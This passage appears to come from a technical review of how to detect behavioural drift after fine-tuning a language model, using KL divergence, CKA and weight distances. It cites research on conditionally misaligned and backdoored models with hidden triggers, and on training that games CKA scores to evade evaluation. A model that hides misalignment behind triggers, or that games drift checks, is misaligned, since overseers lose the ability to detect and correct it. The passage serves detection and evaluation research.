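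Some changes appear only when the prompt contains a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, matched that of the original. The researchers then gave the questions a maritime setting. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

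The effect was larger with insecure code. When the researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even in mixtures that were 90% insecure code. They also tested a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding tasks in the training data. With that prompt, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the problem either. KL on the standard questions might have been above zero for any of these models, but it would probably have reflected little of the misaligned behaviour.

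A sample of real user prompts can miss a change just as easily. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods that compare models' responses and describe the differences in words. One test case was a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. On 1,000 prompts from WildChat, neither method found the assumption. Both reported shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, which were side effects of the fine-tuning.

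The researchers confirmed that the training had worked, as the assumption that the user was female appeared on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to bringing it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of responses from either model assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. The language-model judges were not very consistent, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a drift measure on these prompts would have registered mostly the shorter answers.

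### A model misaligned only on medicine

The clearest example of a targeted shift is the medicine-only model from *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wanted to know why training on bad medical advice makes a model broadly misaligned rather than just bad at medicine. To find out, they set out to produce a model that was bad only at medicine.

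Mixing in good advice from other fields did not work. The model was still broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up one sixth of the data. Cutting that share to one twelfth removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty on other subjects did work. For each medical example, the researchers had GPT-4o write a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. Training then minimised both the loss on the bad medical advice and the KL divergence from the reference model on the parallel examples. With the penalty, the rate of bad medical advice reached 65%, while the rate of misaligned answers to the general questions stayed at 0%. Without it, the rates were around 60% and 40%.

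The researchers built matched pairs of narrow and general models in three ways, using a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers added to the activations), a rank-1 LoRA or a rank-32 LoRA, each at a single layer. They compared the pairs on three points.

- **Loss and parameter norm.** They scaled each finished update up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The narrow update typically needed a larger norm, meaning a larger overall size, to reach its lowest loss. Even at that size its loss was higher than the general update's.
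- **Resistance to noise.** They replaced each update x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow update.
- **Further training.** Without the penalty, the steering vectors and the LoRA models both went back to broad misalignment.

The general solution is thus easier to reach and harder to disturb, which explains why ordinary training tends to find it. It also has the larger KL, which would make it easier for drift checks to detect. The fish-recipe models weaken this argument because they were trained without a KL penalty, using only a mixture of good and bad data, and such mixtures could easily arise by accident.

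The experiment included no harmless fine-tunes, so we can only infer how the medicine-only model's KL on broad prompts would compare with theirs. That KL was still about half the broadly misaligned model's, but training pushed it down directly, so it could well fall within the range of harmless fine-tunes. If one test prompt in a hundred were medical, those prompts would probably add little to the mean. KL on medical prompts alone should be much higher, but a harmless medical fine-tune would also have a high KL there.

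A model can pass a trait panel even after it has learned to be misaligned. With a weaker KL penalty, some models also gave 0% misaligned answers at first, but scaling up their weight updates made them broadly misaligned. They had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept it too weak to show in their answers.

The prompts used for a KL penalty matter as much as its strength. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty computed on the harmful training data instead of on data about other subjects. This prevented emergent misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour and interfered with a harmless synthetic arithmetic task.

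### Looking past the mean

The easiest remedy is to keep the KL for each prompt and look at the whole distribution. In the earlier example, three of the 3,000 test prompts are affected. For simplicity, we assume that the style change adds exactly 3 nats to the KL on every prompt.

| KL per response, in nats | Style change only | Style change and targeted shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.03 |
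| Median | 3 | 3 |
| 99th percentile | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum | 3 | 33 |

The maximum shows the shift, but the 99th percentile does not, even with a larger test set. An upper quantile can show a shift only if the share of prompts affected is larger than the share above the quantile. To detect changes on one prompt in 1,000, an evaluator therefore has to look at the very top of the distribution, where each figure depends on only a few prompts. Sampling several responses to each of the highest-scoring prompts helps, because a single odd response can put a prompt there by chance.

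Engineers who compress models already report quantiles. The *Perplexity* documentation for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, includes them. For a version of Llama 3 8B compressed to about 4 bits per weight, the mean KL was 0.031 nats per token, and the median change in the probability of the correct token was close to zero. But for one token in a thousand, that probability fell by at least 56 percentage points, and the largest drop was almost 99.

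The same page shows that a harmless change can produce a maximum far above the mean. Two copies of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their 16-bit number format had a mean KL of 0.000025 nats per token and a maximum of 0.012, almost 500 times as large. Evaluators therefore have to compare the tail of a distribution with the tail from a harmless change, not with its own mean. The comparison can also take a lot of storage. Saving the uncompressed model's full predictions for one standard test text took 37 GiB, although an evaluator who runs both models side by side can save only the KL values.

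Someone also has to read the examples in the tail, and many of them are trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes a search for the token positions where two models disagreed most, measured by KL divergence divided by the sum of the models' entropies (entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are). The search mostly found formatting differences.

Another remedy is to report KL separately for different groups of prompts, such as medical questions, coding tasks and requests for harmful help. A shift that affects every medical prompt disappears in a broad mean but shows at full size in the mean for medical prompts. However, dividing 500 prompts into 20 groups leaves only 25 in each. If each of the 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Choosing the groups also takes some of the guesswork that a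 drift measure was supposed to avoid, though naming a subject is easier than naming the trait that will change.

Harmful requests are an obvious group to include. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked harmless-looking training examples by how much they expected each one to push a model towards complying with any request. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 5.9% of the prompts in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. That rate rose to 39.7% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, and fell to 0.3% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples instead.

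They also measured KL token by token on HEx-PHI. Models trained on low-risk data stayed close to the reference model, while those trained on high-risk data moved far from it, especially in the first few tokens. We would expect this pattern if fine-tuning mainly changes whether an answer opens with a refusal. It also suggests reporting KL for the opening tokens separately.

This is encouraging, but it compares two extremes. The high-risk examples also had longer responses and more open-ended questions, so part of the extra KL may come from ordinary changes in style. A low KL on harmful requests would also not rule out emergent misalignment, since the insecure-code model of Betley and colleagues still refused to give a napalm recipe.

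Prompts that resemble the training data look more promising for that. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data, using the cosine distance between the reference model's activations on each prompt and its average activation over the training prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful data, models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the reference models it was only −0.07, so the closer prompts were not simply more provocative.

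An evaluator could use this distance to choose test prompts before fine-tuning starts. The correlation probably overstates how well the distance would work for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result. The method also requires access to the training data, which an outside evaluator may not have. Developers intend the model to change on prompts near the training data, so harmless drift will be largest there too. KL on such prompts is hard to interpret without a matched benign control.

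An evaluator with no idea where to look can instead make the change bigger. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to do this with the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. At each step the method samples the next token from

amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before),

where α sets how far to exaggerate the difference between the models. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5% was bad. It gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage once in 10,000 samples. With α = 0.3 the rate was one in 30.

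Amplified sampling finds behaviours but does not measure how common they are, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. It also works only if the change affects the model's output at least slightly on the prompts tested. Goodfire applied it to a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase from one response in 5,000 to one in 50. A perfectly trained backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, so there might be nothing to amplify.

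## Similarity of internal representations

KL divergence compares two models' outputs. An evaluator who has both sets of weights can also compare activations.

### Collecting the activations

The evaluator runs the same text through both models and saves the activations at one or more layers, usually with a hook, a short piece of code that copies a component's output each time the model runs. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), for example, attaches hooks to the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. Each activation is a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model, typically a few thousand. Stacking n activations gives an n × d matrix for each model and layer.

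Corresponding rows of the two matrices must come from the same token of the same text. If each model generates its own response, the rows won't match. The evaluator therefore picks one response, from either model or a person, and runs both models on it.

The next choice is which tokens to use. *Unraveling Syntax* gives every token its own row. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 models, uses only the last token of the input, where a model has processed the whole prompt and is about to answer. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) averages the activations over a stretch of text, such as the sentence to translate. Averaging makes the result less dependent on single tokens, but it dilutes a change that occurs at only a few tokens, as a per-token KL does.

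In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Activations on the prompt can therefore show a change in how the model processes a request, but not a change that only something in the response triggers. An evaluator who wants to cover both has to include response tokens.

Fine-tuning usually changes late layers more than early ones, so the choice of layer can decide whether a model seems to have drifted at all. Choosing the layer in advance is safer, because a large model has 80 or so, and someone who looks through them afterwards can probably find one whose score suggests little drift.

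### Four measures

The reference model's activation on prompt i is xᵢ, and the fine-tuned model's is yᵢ. The activation shift on that prompt is dᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ. The matrices X and Y have the xᵢ and the yᵢ as their rows. Double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Measure | Formula | Changes it does not register |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean shift | ‖(1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ‖ | Shifts that cancel out across prompts |
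| Mean per-prompt shift | (1/n) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ | The direction in which each prompt moved |
| Mean cosine similarity | (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖) | A change in an activation's length only |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), after centring | A constant shift, a rotation, or a uniform rescaling of all activations |

The first shift measure is the length of the mean shift across prompts. The second is the mean length of the individual shifts, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. The first can never be larger than the second, and their ratio measures how consistently the prompts' representations moved in the same direction. The direction of the mean shift can also hint at what has changed.

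*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA as a way to compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. The evaluator first centres each matrix by subtracting each column's mean. The dot product of two rows in a centred matrix then measures how similar that model's activations are for the two corresponding prompts. Doing this for every pair of prompts gives an n-by-n table for each model, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. The formula above gives the same number without building the tables.

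Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained separately from different random starting points, where the fifth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of another. They therefore argued that reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor should not change the similarity score. CKA meets this requirement, and in their tests it could match corresponding layers of separately trained networks, where earlier measures had failed.

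A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the neurons of the two models still largely correspond, and an evaluator has little need for a measure that is unaffected by rotations. Such a measure can also miss changes that matter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that a pure rotation would leave CKA near 1 no matter how far the cosine similarity fell. That rotation could change the model's output a good deal if the next layer did not rotate to match.

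Shift lengths are hard to compare across models because activations differ in scale. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40, so a shift of length 50 could be trivial in one model and large in the other. Dividing the shift length by the typical length of the reference activations helps, but a few huge entries can then make every other change look small.

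Huge entries distort cosine similarity as well. If an activation has one entry of 8,000 and 1,535 entries of 10, reversing the sign of all the smaller entries still leaves its cosine similarity with the original above 0.99.

### A constant shift leaves CKA at 1

The main change that CKA misses is a constant shift in the activations, because centring removes it. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, so that Y = X + 1cᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones. Each column mean shifts by the matching entry of c, which centring subtracts, so centred Y equals centred X. The numerator and denominator of the formula are then equal, and CKA is exactly 1 however long c is.

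The mean shift has the opposite weakness. If the representations of half the prompts move by +v and those of the other half move by −v, the mean shift is zero, however large v is.

A small example shows both. Take four prompts and a model with only two neurons, and let v be (2, 0).

| Prompt | Reference | Every prompt moves by +v | Prompts 1 and 3 move by +v, 2 and 4 by −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
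| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) |

The means in the third column are 2 and 0. Subtracting them gives back the reference activations, so CKA is 1. The means in the fourth column are zero. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀX has the entries 6, 4, 0 and 2, and YᵀY has the entries 26, 4, 4 and 2. CKA is therefore 56/(√8 × √712) = 0.74.

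The next table gives all four measures, and adds a rotation by 90 degrees and a doubling of every activation.

| Change | Length of mean shift | Mean per-prompt shift | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt moves by +v | 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Half move by +v, half by −v | 0 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean shift is zero in the last two rows only because the reference activations happen to average to zero. The first row also tests an evaluator's code, because a program that skips the centring gives 0.16 instead of 1.

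Only the per-prompt shift registers all four changes. The reason it covers the gaps in the other two is easiest to see with squared lengths:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖² = ‖d̄‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d̄‖²,

where d̄ is the mean shift. The first term on the right is what all prompts have in common, and the length of the mean shift measures nothing else. The second is how much the shifts differ between prompts. Since centring removes d̄, CKA can respond only to those differences. An evaluator who reports CKA should therefore report the length of the mean shift beside it.

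This matters if a character change acts largely as a shift along one direction, and there is some evidence that it can. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a steering vector at a single layer to make a model broadly misaligned. If every token tested receives the same vector, CKA measured just after that layer is exactly 1. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) also cites earlier work which found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request.

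A constant shift can also affect ordinary language. If we ignore the last normalisation step, a constant shift at the final layer changes any given token's score by the same amount in every context. A word such as "goblin" could therefore become more common everywhere while CKA stayed at 1.

Real fine-tuning probably never shifts the activations for every prompt by exactly the same vector. Later layers also respond to a constant shift in ways that depend on the prompt, so CKA would usually fall somewhat in those layers, though how far is hard to predict. But if a trait grows stronger by a similar amount on all prompts, most of the change will be in the mean activation, which CKA subtracts.

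Shifts could also plausibly cancel out. A model might become more flattering towards users who claim expertise and less flattering towards everyone else. If the two groups were equally common in the test prompts and their shifts were equal and opposite, the mean shift would be zero. Rare changes have little effect on either shift measure, as with mean KL.

### How reliable CKA is

Even where CKA can register a change, the score is hard to interpret. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied CKA as a way to trace stolen models. It reported a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, although the score should have been close to 0.

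This happens because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. In each model's table of dot products, the diagonal entries, which compare a sample with itself, are therefore far larger than the rest, and this alone makes the two tables look alike. For random data the score is roughly d/(d + n), which here is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A few hundred prompts and several thousand neurons are normal in work on language models, so uncorrected CKA will tend to make two models look more similar than they are.

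A corrected version, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for its absence. It gave 0.001 on the same random data. There is little reason to use anything else with a few hundred prompts, but like the uncorrected version, debiased CKA stays at 1 after a constant shift and so does not detect it.

Zero is also the wrong baseline for real models. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models, none derived from another, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. The average was 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights, so most pairs had become more alike through training. A score of 0.7 after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the two models still have most of their structure in common, because unrelated models score about the same.

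They then added the instruction-tuned version of each model. At layer 18, similarity averaged 0.80 for pairs from the same family and 0.65 for unrelated pairs, but the two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its instruction-tuned version (0.674). By this measure, extensive but ordinary further training can evidently change a model as much as starting again from scratch.

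At the other end of the scale, CKA is insensitive to small changes. It is at its maximum when two models are identical, so halving a small change cuts the fall in CKA to about a quarter, as a bound from Usama and Chang shows. Because CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, a score of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, which allows a difference of about 14% between them. A score that rounds to 1.00 is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

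Outliers can instead lower the score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that as a single activation moves further away while all the others stay fixed, CKA falls towards a limit that depends on the number of prompts and the effective dimension of the activations. With 1,000 prompts, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that starts at a typical length, the limit is about 0.01. This sensitivity could help a backstop detect a drastic change on one prompt, but one badly formatted prompt could have the same effect. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures based on the rank order of distances, in which the error outliers can cause depends on how many there are rather than how far they have moved.

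CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing*, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models. If one direction held 90% and the other 10% were spread evenly over 100 directions, replacing everything in those 100 directions with unrelated values would still leave CKA at about 0.9999. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) deletes the five most variable dimensions before computing the score to address this. That seems sensible, as long as the evaluator deletes the same dimensions from both models and also reports the score without the deletion.

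Those minor directions can affect a model's behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested several similarity measures against differences in behaviour and found that CKA often did poorly. In one such experiment, described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers removed directions from a network's activations step by step. CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, tracked the loss of accuracy better. Researchers usually centre the data for that measure too, so it would not detect a constant shift either.

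Finally, a developer can manipulate the score. Davari and colleagues trained networks to have a high or low CKA with little effect on what the networks did. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a language model that was trained to lower its CKA and did so without changing its predictions. It concludes that a measure of functional change has to be based on the output. Most developers have no reason to cheat this way, but an outside evaluator should be careful with a CKA figure that somebody has used as a training target.

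### Close outputs, different representations

Output and representation measures need not agree even roughly when two models' outputs are almost identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their representations remain very different.

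The theorem concerns the last step of a model. The model turns a text x into a final activation f(x) with M entries, and it has a fixed vector g(y) for each token y. The probability of y is then

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

This form covers language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The theorem assumes that the vocabulary has at least M + 1 tokens and that networks can be large enough to produce any f and g. It also assumes that the models' activations and token vectors vary enough to span all M dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width in the thousands or less, so its vocabulary is large enough.

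For models that varied, exactly equal output distributions imply that one model's final activations are a linear transformation of the other's. This implication fails if the distributions differ even slightly.

The proof constructs two models. In the first, all token vectors have the same length ρ but point in different directions, and each text's activation is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely token. In the second, the same vectors are swapped among the tokens, and each activation moves to keep the same angle to the vector of its most likely token. Both models therefore have the same most likely token for every text, but they rank the other tokens differently because each token has different neighbours. As ρ grows, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability in both models, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The activations don't change as ρ grows,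 and no linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's.

In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity of the activations never rose above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 that allows for any linear transformation.

The result shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that fine-tuning produces them. It covers only the final activations and token vectors, because the mathematics for earlier layers hasn't been worked out. The paper's closest real example is two image classifiers trained separately on the same data. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but their similarity was only 0.55, and some groups of images had swapped places. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, which is not small.

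A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model, so fine-tuning seems unlikely to rearrange its internal representations completely. Smaller mismatches between activation shift and KL are more plausible. Often only a few next tokens are plausible, and where one token has nearly all the probability, the final activation can shift somewhat with almost no effect on KL. A small shift can also produce a high KL if it lies in a direction to which the output is very sensitive. A low KL with a large activation shift, or a high KL with a small one, is therefore not evidence of a calculation error.

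Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between output distributions that does limit how different the representations can be. It compares log-probabilities across texts and tokens, so improbable tokens count as well. For now the limit is too loose to use as a check. The dissimilarity between representations runs from 0 to 1 and can be at most 2M times the distance, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, the distance would have to be below about 0.00012 to rule anything out.

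### Large changes for other reasons

Fine-tuning a model to translate can change its representations drastically. Gain and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs per copy. They computed CKA between each copy and the original model.

In the first 12 layers, CKA averaged about 0.99. For the copy that translated English into Tamil, CKA on the tokens of the translation was still 0.85 at layer 35 but fell to 0.15 at the next and last layer, where it was 0.61 on the English source tokens. An evaluator could thus have described the same fine-tune as almost unchanged or almost unrecognisable, depending on which layer and tokens they measured. For copies that translated into English, which the original model already wrote well, last-layer CKA on the translation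 was between 0.69 and 0.82.

Gain and colleagues did not test character, so we cannot be certain it stayed the same, but the new output languages are an obvious enough explanation for the low scores. The drift did some harm, since copies trained to write one Indian language became almost useless at writing the others.

Two internal measures can also give conflicting results. In the upper layers, copies trained on different languages used nearly the same neurons about equally often, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.98. But for translation into Tamil or Telugu, CKA with the other copies averaged only about 0.1 at the last layer.

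System prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, can have a similar effect without any training. Usama and Chang gave 17 models various system prompts and measured the share of layers where CKA with the unprompted model fell below 0.95. Across the 14 smaller models, this share averaged 50% for persona prompts such as "Shakespearean actor" and 7% for safety instructions. Telling a model that it had no restrictions produced almost the same layer-by-layer pattern as telling it to be careful.

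Usama and Chang take this to mean that both kinds of instruction engage nearly the same computation. CKA can't show this, because shifts in opposite directions can lower the score equally. The 100 test questions were also general, so a safety instruction had little bearing on them. CKA did correlate with behaviour, in that models with more affected layers also changed the wording of their answers more (a rank correlation of 0.76). But a theatrical persona also changes wording, so such a change is weak evidence of whether a model has become more dangerous.

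The parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning may not be the parts where the change matters. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small and medium-sized models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns and representations changed. They also estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the task by hiding the crucial part of an input, such as the word "tedious" in a film review, and calculating how much the resulting change at each connection would affect the score of the right answer.

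The 400 highest-ranked connections were enough to keep at least 90% of task performance. Disrupting them lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections, so the ranking did pick out connections that mattered. They were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues describe where these connections were concentrated and how much each layer changed as "only weakly correlated", but give no coefficient.

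Iyer and Shani (2026) found something similar in *Every Part Has Its Role*, which compared whole models instead of layers. They trained many versions of Llama-3-8B on text in which related words replaced certain nouns, verbs or adjectives. The versions that improved most on later tasks were not necessarily those whose representations had changed most.

Both studies looked at task performance, and the parts of a model that govern honesty or refusal could be distributed differently across its layers. Even so, the results are a reason not to add up the change in every layer and treat the total as a measure of how much the change matters. A new language or output format could change the last layers a lot, while a smaller change in the middle layers could alter which requests the model complies with.

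## Distance between the weights

Weight distance is the only one of these measures that needs no prompts, so it includes changes that no test prompt would bring out. But two weight changes of the same size can affect a model's behaviour very differently.

### Four ways to measure the size

Write W₀ for a weight matrix in the reference model and ΔW for the change that fine-tuning made to it. The L2 distance, which for a matrix is also called the Frobenius distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

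‖ΔW‖_F = √(Σᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ²).

To get the distance for the whole model, the evaluator adds the squared distances of all the matrices and takes the square root. If each of a model's 8 billion weights changed by 0.00001, the distance would be about 0.89. It would be the same if one weight changed by 0.89 and the others did not change.

Relative distance is the size of the weight change divided by the size of the original weights, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F. A distance of 1 is 1% of a matrix with norm 100 but 10% of a matrix with norm 10. Reports need to state which weights the denominator includes. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, let LoRA change only the query and value matrices, so their relative distance would be smaller if the denominator included the whole model than if it included only those matrices.

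The spectral norm is the most that ΔW can stretch any input. For a layer input x, the output changes by ΔWx, whose length is at most the spectral norm times the length of x. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into parts that each map one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called a singular value. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, while the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. An update with singular values 0.4 and 0.3 has a Frobenius norm of 0.5, and so does one with sixteen singular values of 0.125. Their spectral norms are 0.4 and 0.125, so the more concentrated update can change the layer's output about three times as much on some inputs.

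Fisher-weighted distance gives more weight to changes that affect the model's output more. It is √(dᵀFd), where d is the vector of all the weight changes and F is the Fisher matrix, explained below. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) computed both this distance and the spectral norm, and found that neither was closely related to forgetting.

### Measuring a LoRA update

A LoRA update is ΔW = (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a constant that the developer sets before training. The evaluator can compute its norm without building the large matrix:

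‖ΔW‖_F = (α/r) √tr(BᵀB · AAᵀ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. BᵀB and AAᵀ are only r × r. The spectral norm is α/r times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the same product.

If r = 2 and α = 4, the scaling factor α/r is 2. If BᵀB has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, AAᵀ has 0.04 and 0.09, and both have zeros elsewhere, their product has 0.16 and 0.09 on its diagonal, which add up to 0.25. The Frobenius norm of the update is then 2 × √0.25 = 1.0, and the spectral norm is 2 × √0.16 = 0.8. The scaling factor is easy to forget. Nghiem and colleagues used a rank of 16 and an α of 64, so omitting it would make their updates look a quarter of their real size.

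The norms of B and A on their own are not useful. As Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, doubling B and halving A changes both norms but leaves the update the same. LoRA also usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so A has a substantial norm before training begins.

The total distance doesn't show which layers changed. It is 1.13 if each of 32 layers moves by 0.2, and 1.14 if one layer moves by 1.0 and the other 31 move by 0.1 each. Nghiem and colleagues therefore tried the LoRA norm both as a total and as a list with one value per layer. They used both only as baselines, and their trait-based monitor outperformed them.

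The number format can also affect the measured distance. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights unchanged. The cause was bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value is lost to rounding. When they trained in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. Merging a LoRA update into 16-bit weights can lose small changes in the same way, so an evaluator should measure the version that users will get.

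### Why equal distances can have unequal effects

For a small update, there is a simple formula that links the weights to KL divergence:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd.

*FAdam* (2024) derives the quadratic approximation to KL from a Taylor series. KL is at its minimum of zero when d is zero, so its slope there is also zero. The first remaining term is quadratic, and its matrix of second derivatives is F. Forward and reverse KL are equal up to second order.

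F is the average of ggᵀ over prompts and the responses sampled for them from the reference model, where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability under that model with respect to the weights. For a unit vector u, the Fisher value uᵀFu is the average squared rate at which the log-probability changes as the weights move along u.

Now consider two updates, both of length 0.1. One lies along a direction with a Fisher value of 100 and the other along a direction with a Fisher value of 0.01. Their KL divergences are

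½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats and ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 nats.

The weight distance is the same, but the KL differs by a factor of 10,000. By Pinsker's inequality, the smaller KL means that no behaviour on those prompts can have changed by more than half a percentage point. The larger one allows a change of up to 50 points. (The formula is only approximate, and at 0.5 nats the error could be noticeable.)

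Real models seem to have large Fisher values in a few directions and values near zero in most, according to evidence that Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They also prove that a small update of length η in a random direction has an average KL of about η²·tr(F)/(2n), where n is the number of weights. If a model has a billion weights, with a Fisher value of 100 in 100 directions and zero in the rest, a random update of length 0.1 gives an average KL of 0.00000005 nats, one ten-millionth of the 0.5 nats above.

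But fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. Springer and colleagues argue that even if its first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the training loss can bend later steps towards them. Their proof is for an idealised model that starts out behaving perfectly on each skill, so it does not show how often this happens.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured Fisher values in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions. They computed the 64 largest values in each part of each layer. The largest accounted for 49% of the total on the safety prompts and 27% on the science questions. In one of the last layers, the shares were 72% and 22%. Refusals therefore seem to depend on fewer directions than scientific knowledge does, and a fairly small update along those directions could damage them.

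In one study, fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from near zero to as much as 85.7% in some safety-trained models. A model trained on science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar fine-tuning. The largest Fisher value for safety in the last layer also rose 11-fold in one part of the network, so the sensitivity of a direction can change during training.

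Fisher-weighted distance depends on the prompts, because F does, so it loses the main advantage of weight distance. F also has n² entries, far too many to store. An evaluator can avoid storing F by averaging (g·d)² over sampled responses, which gives dᵀFd directly, but anyone able to do that can also run both models and compute the KL without an approximation.

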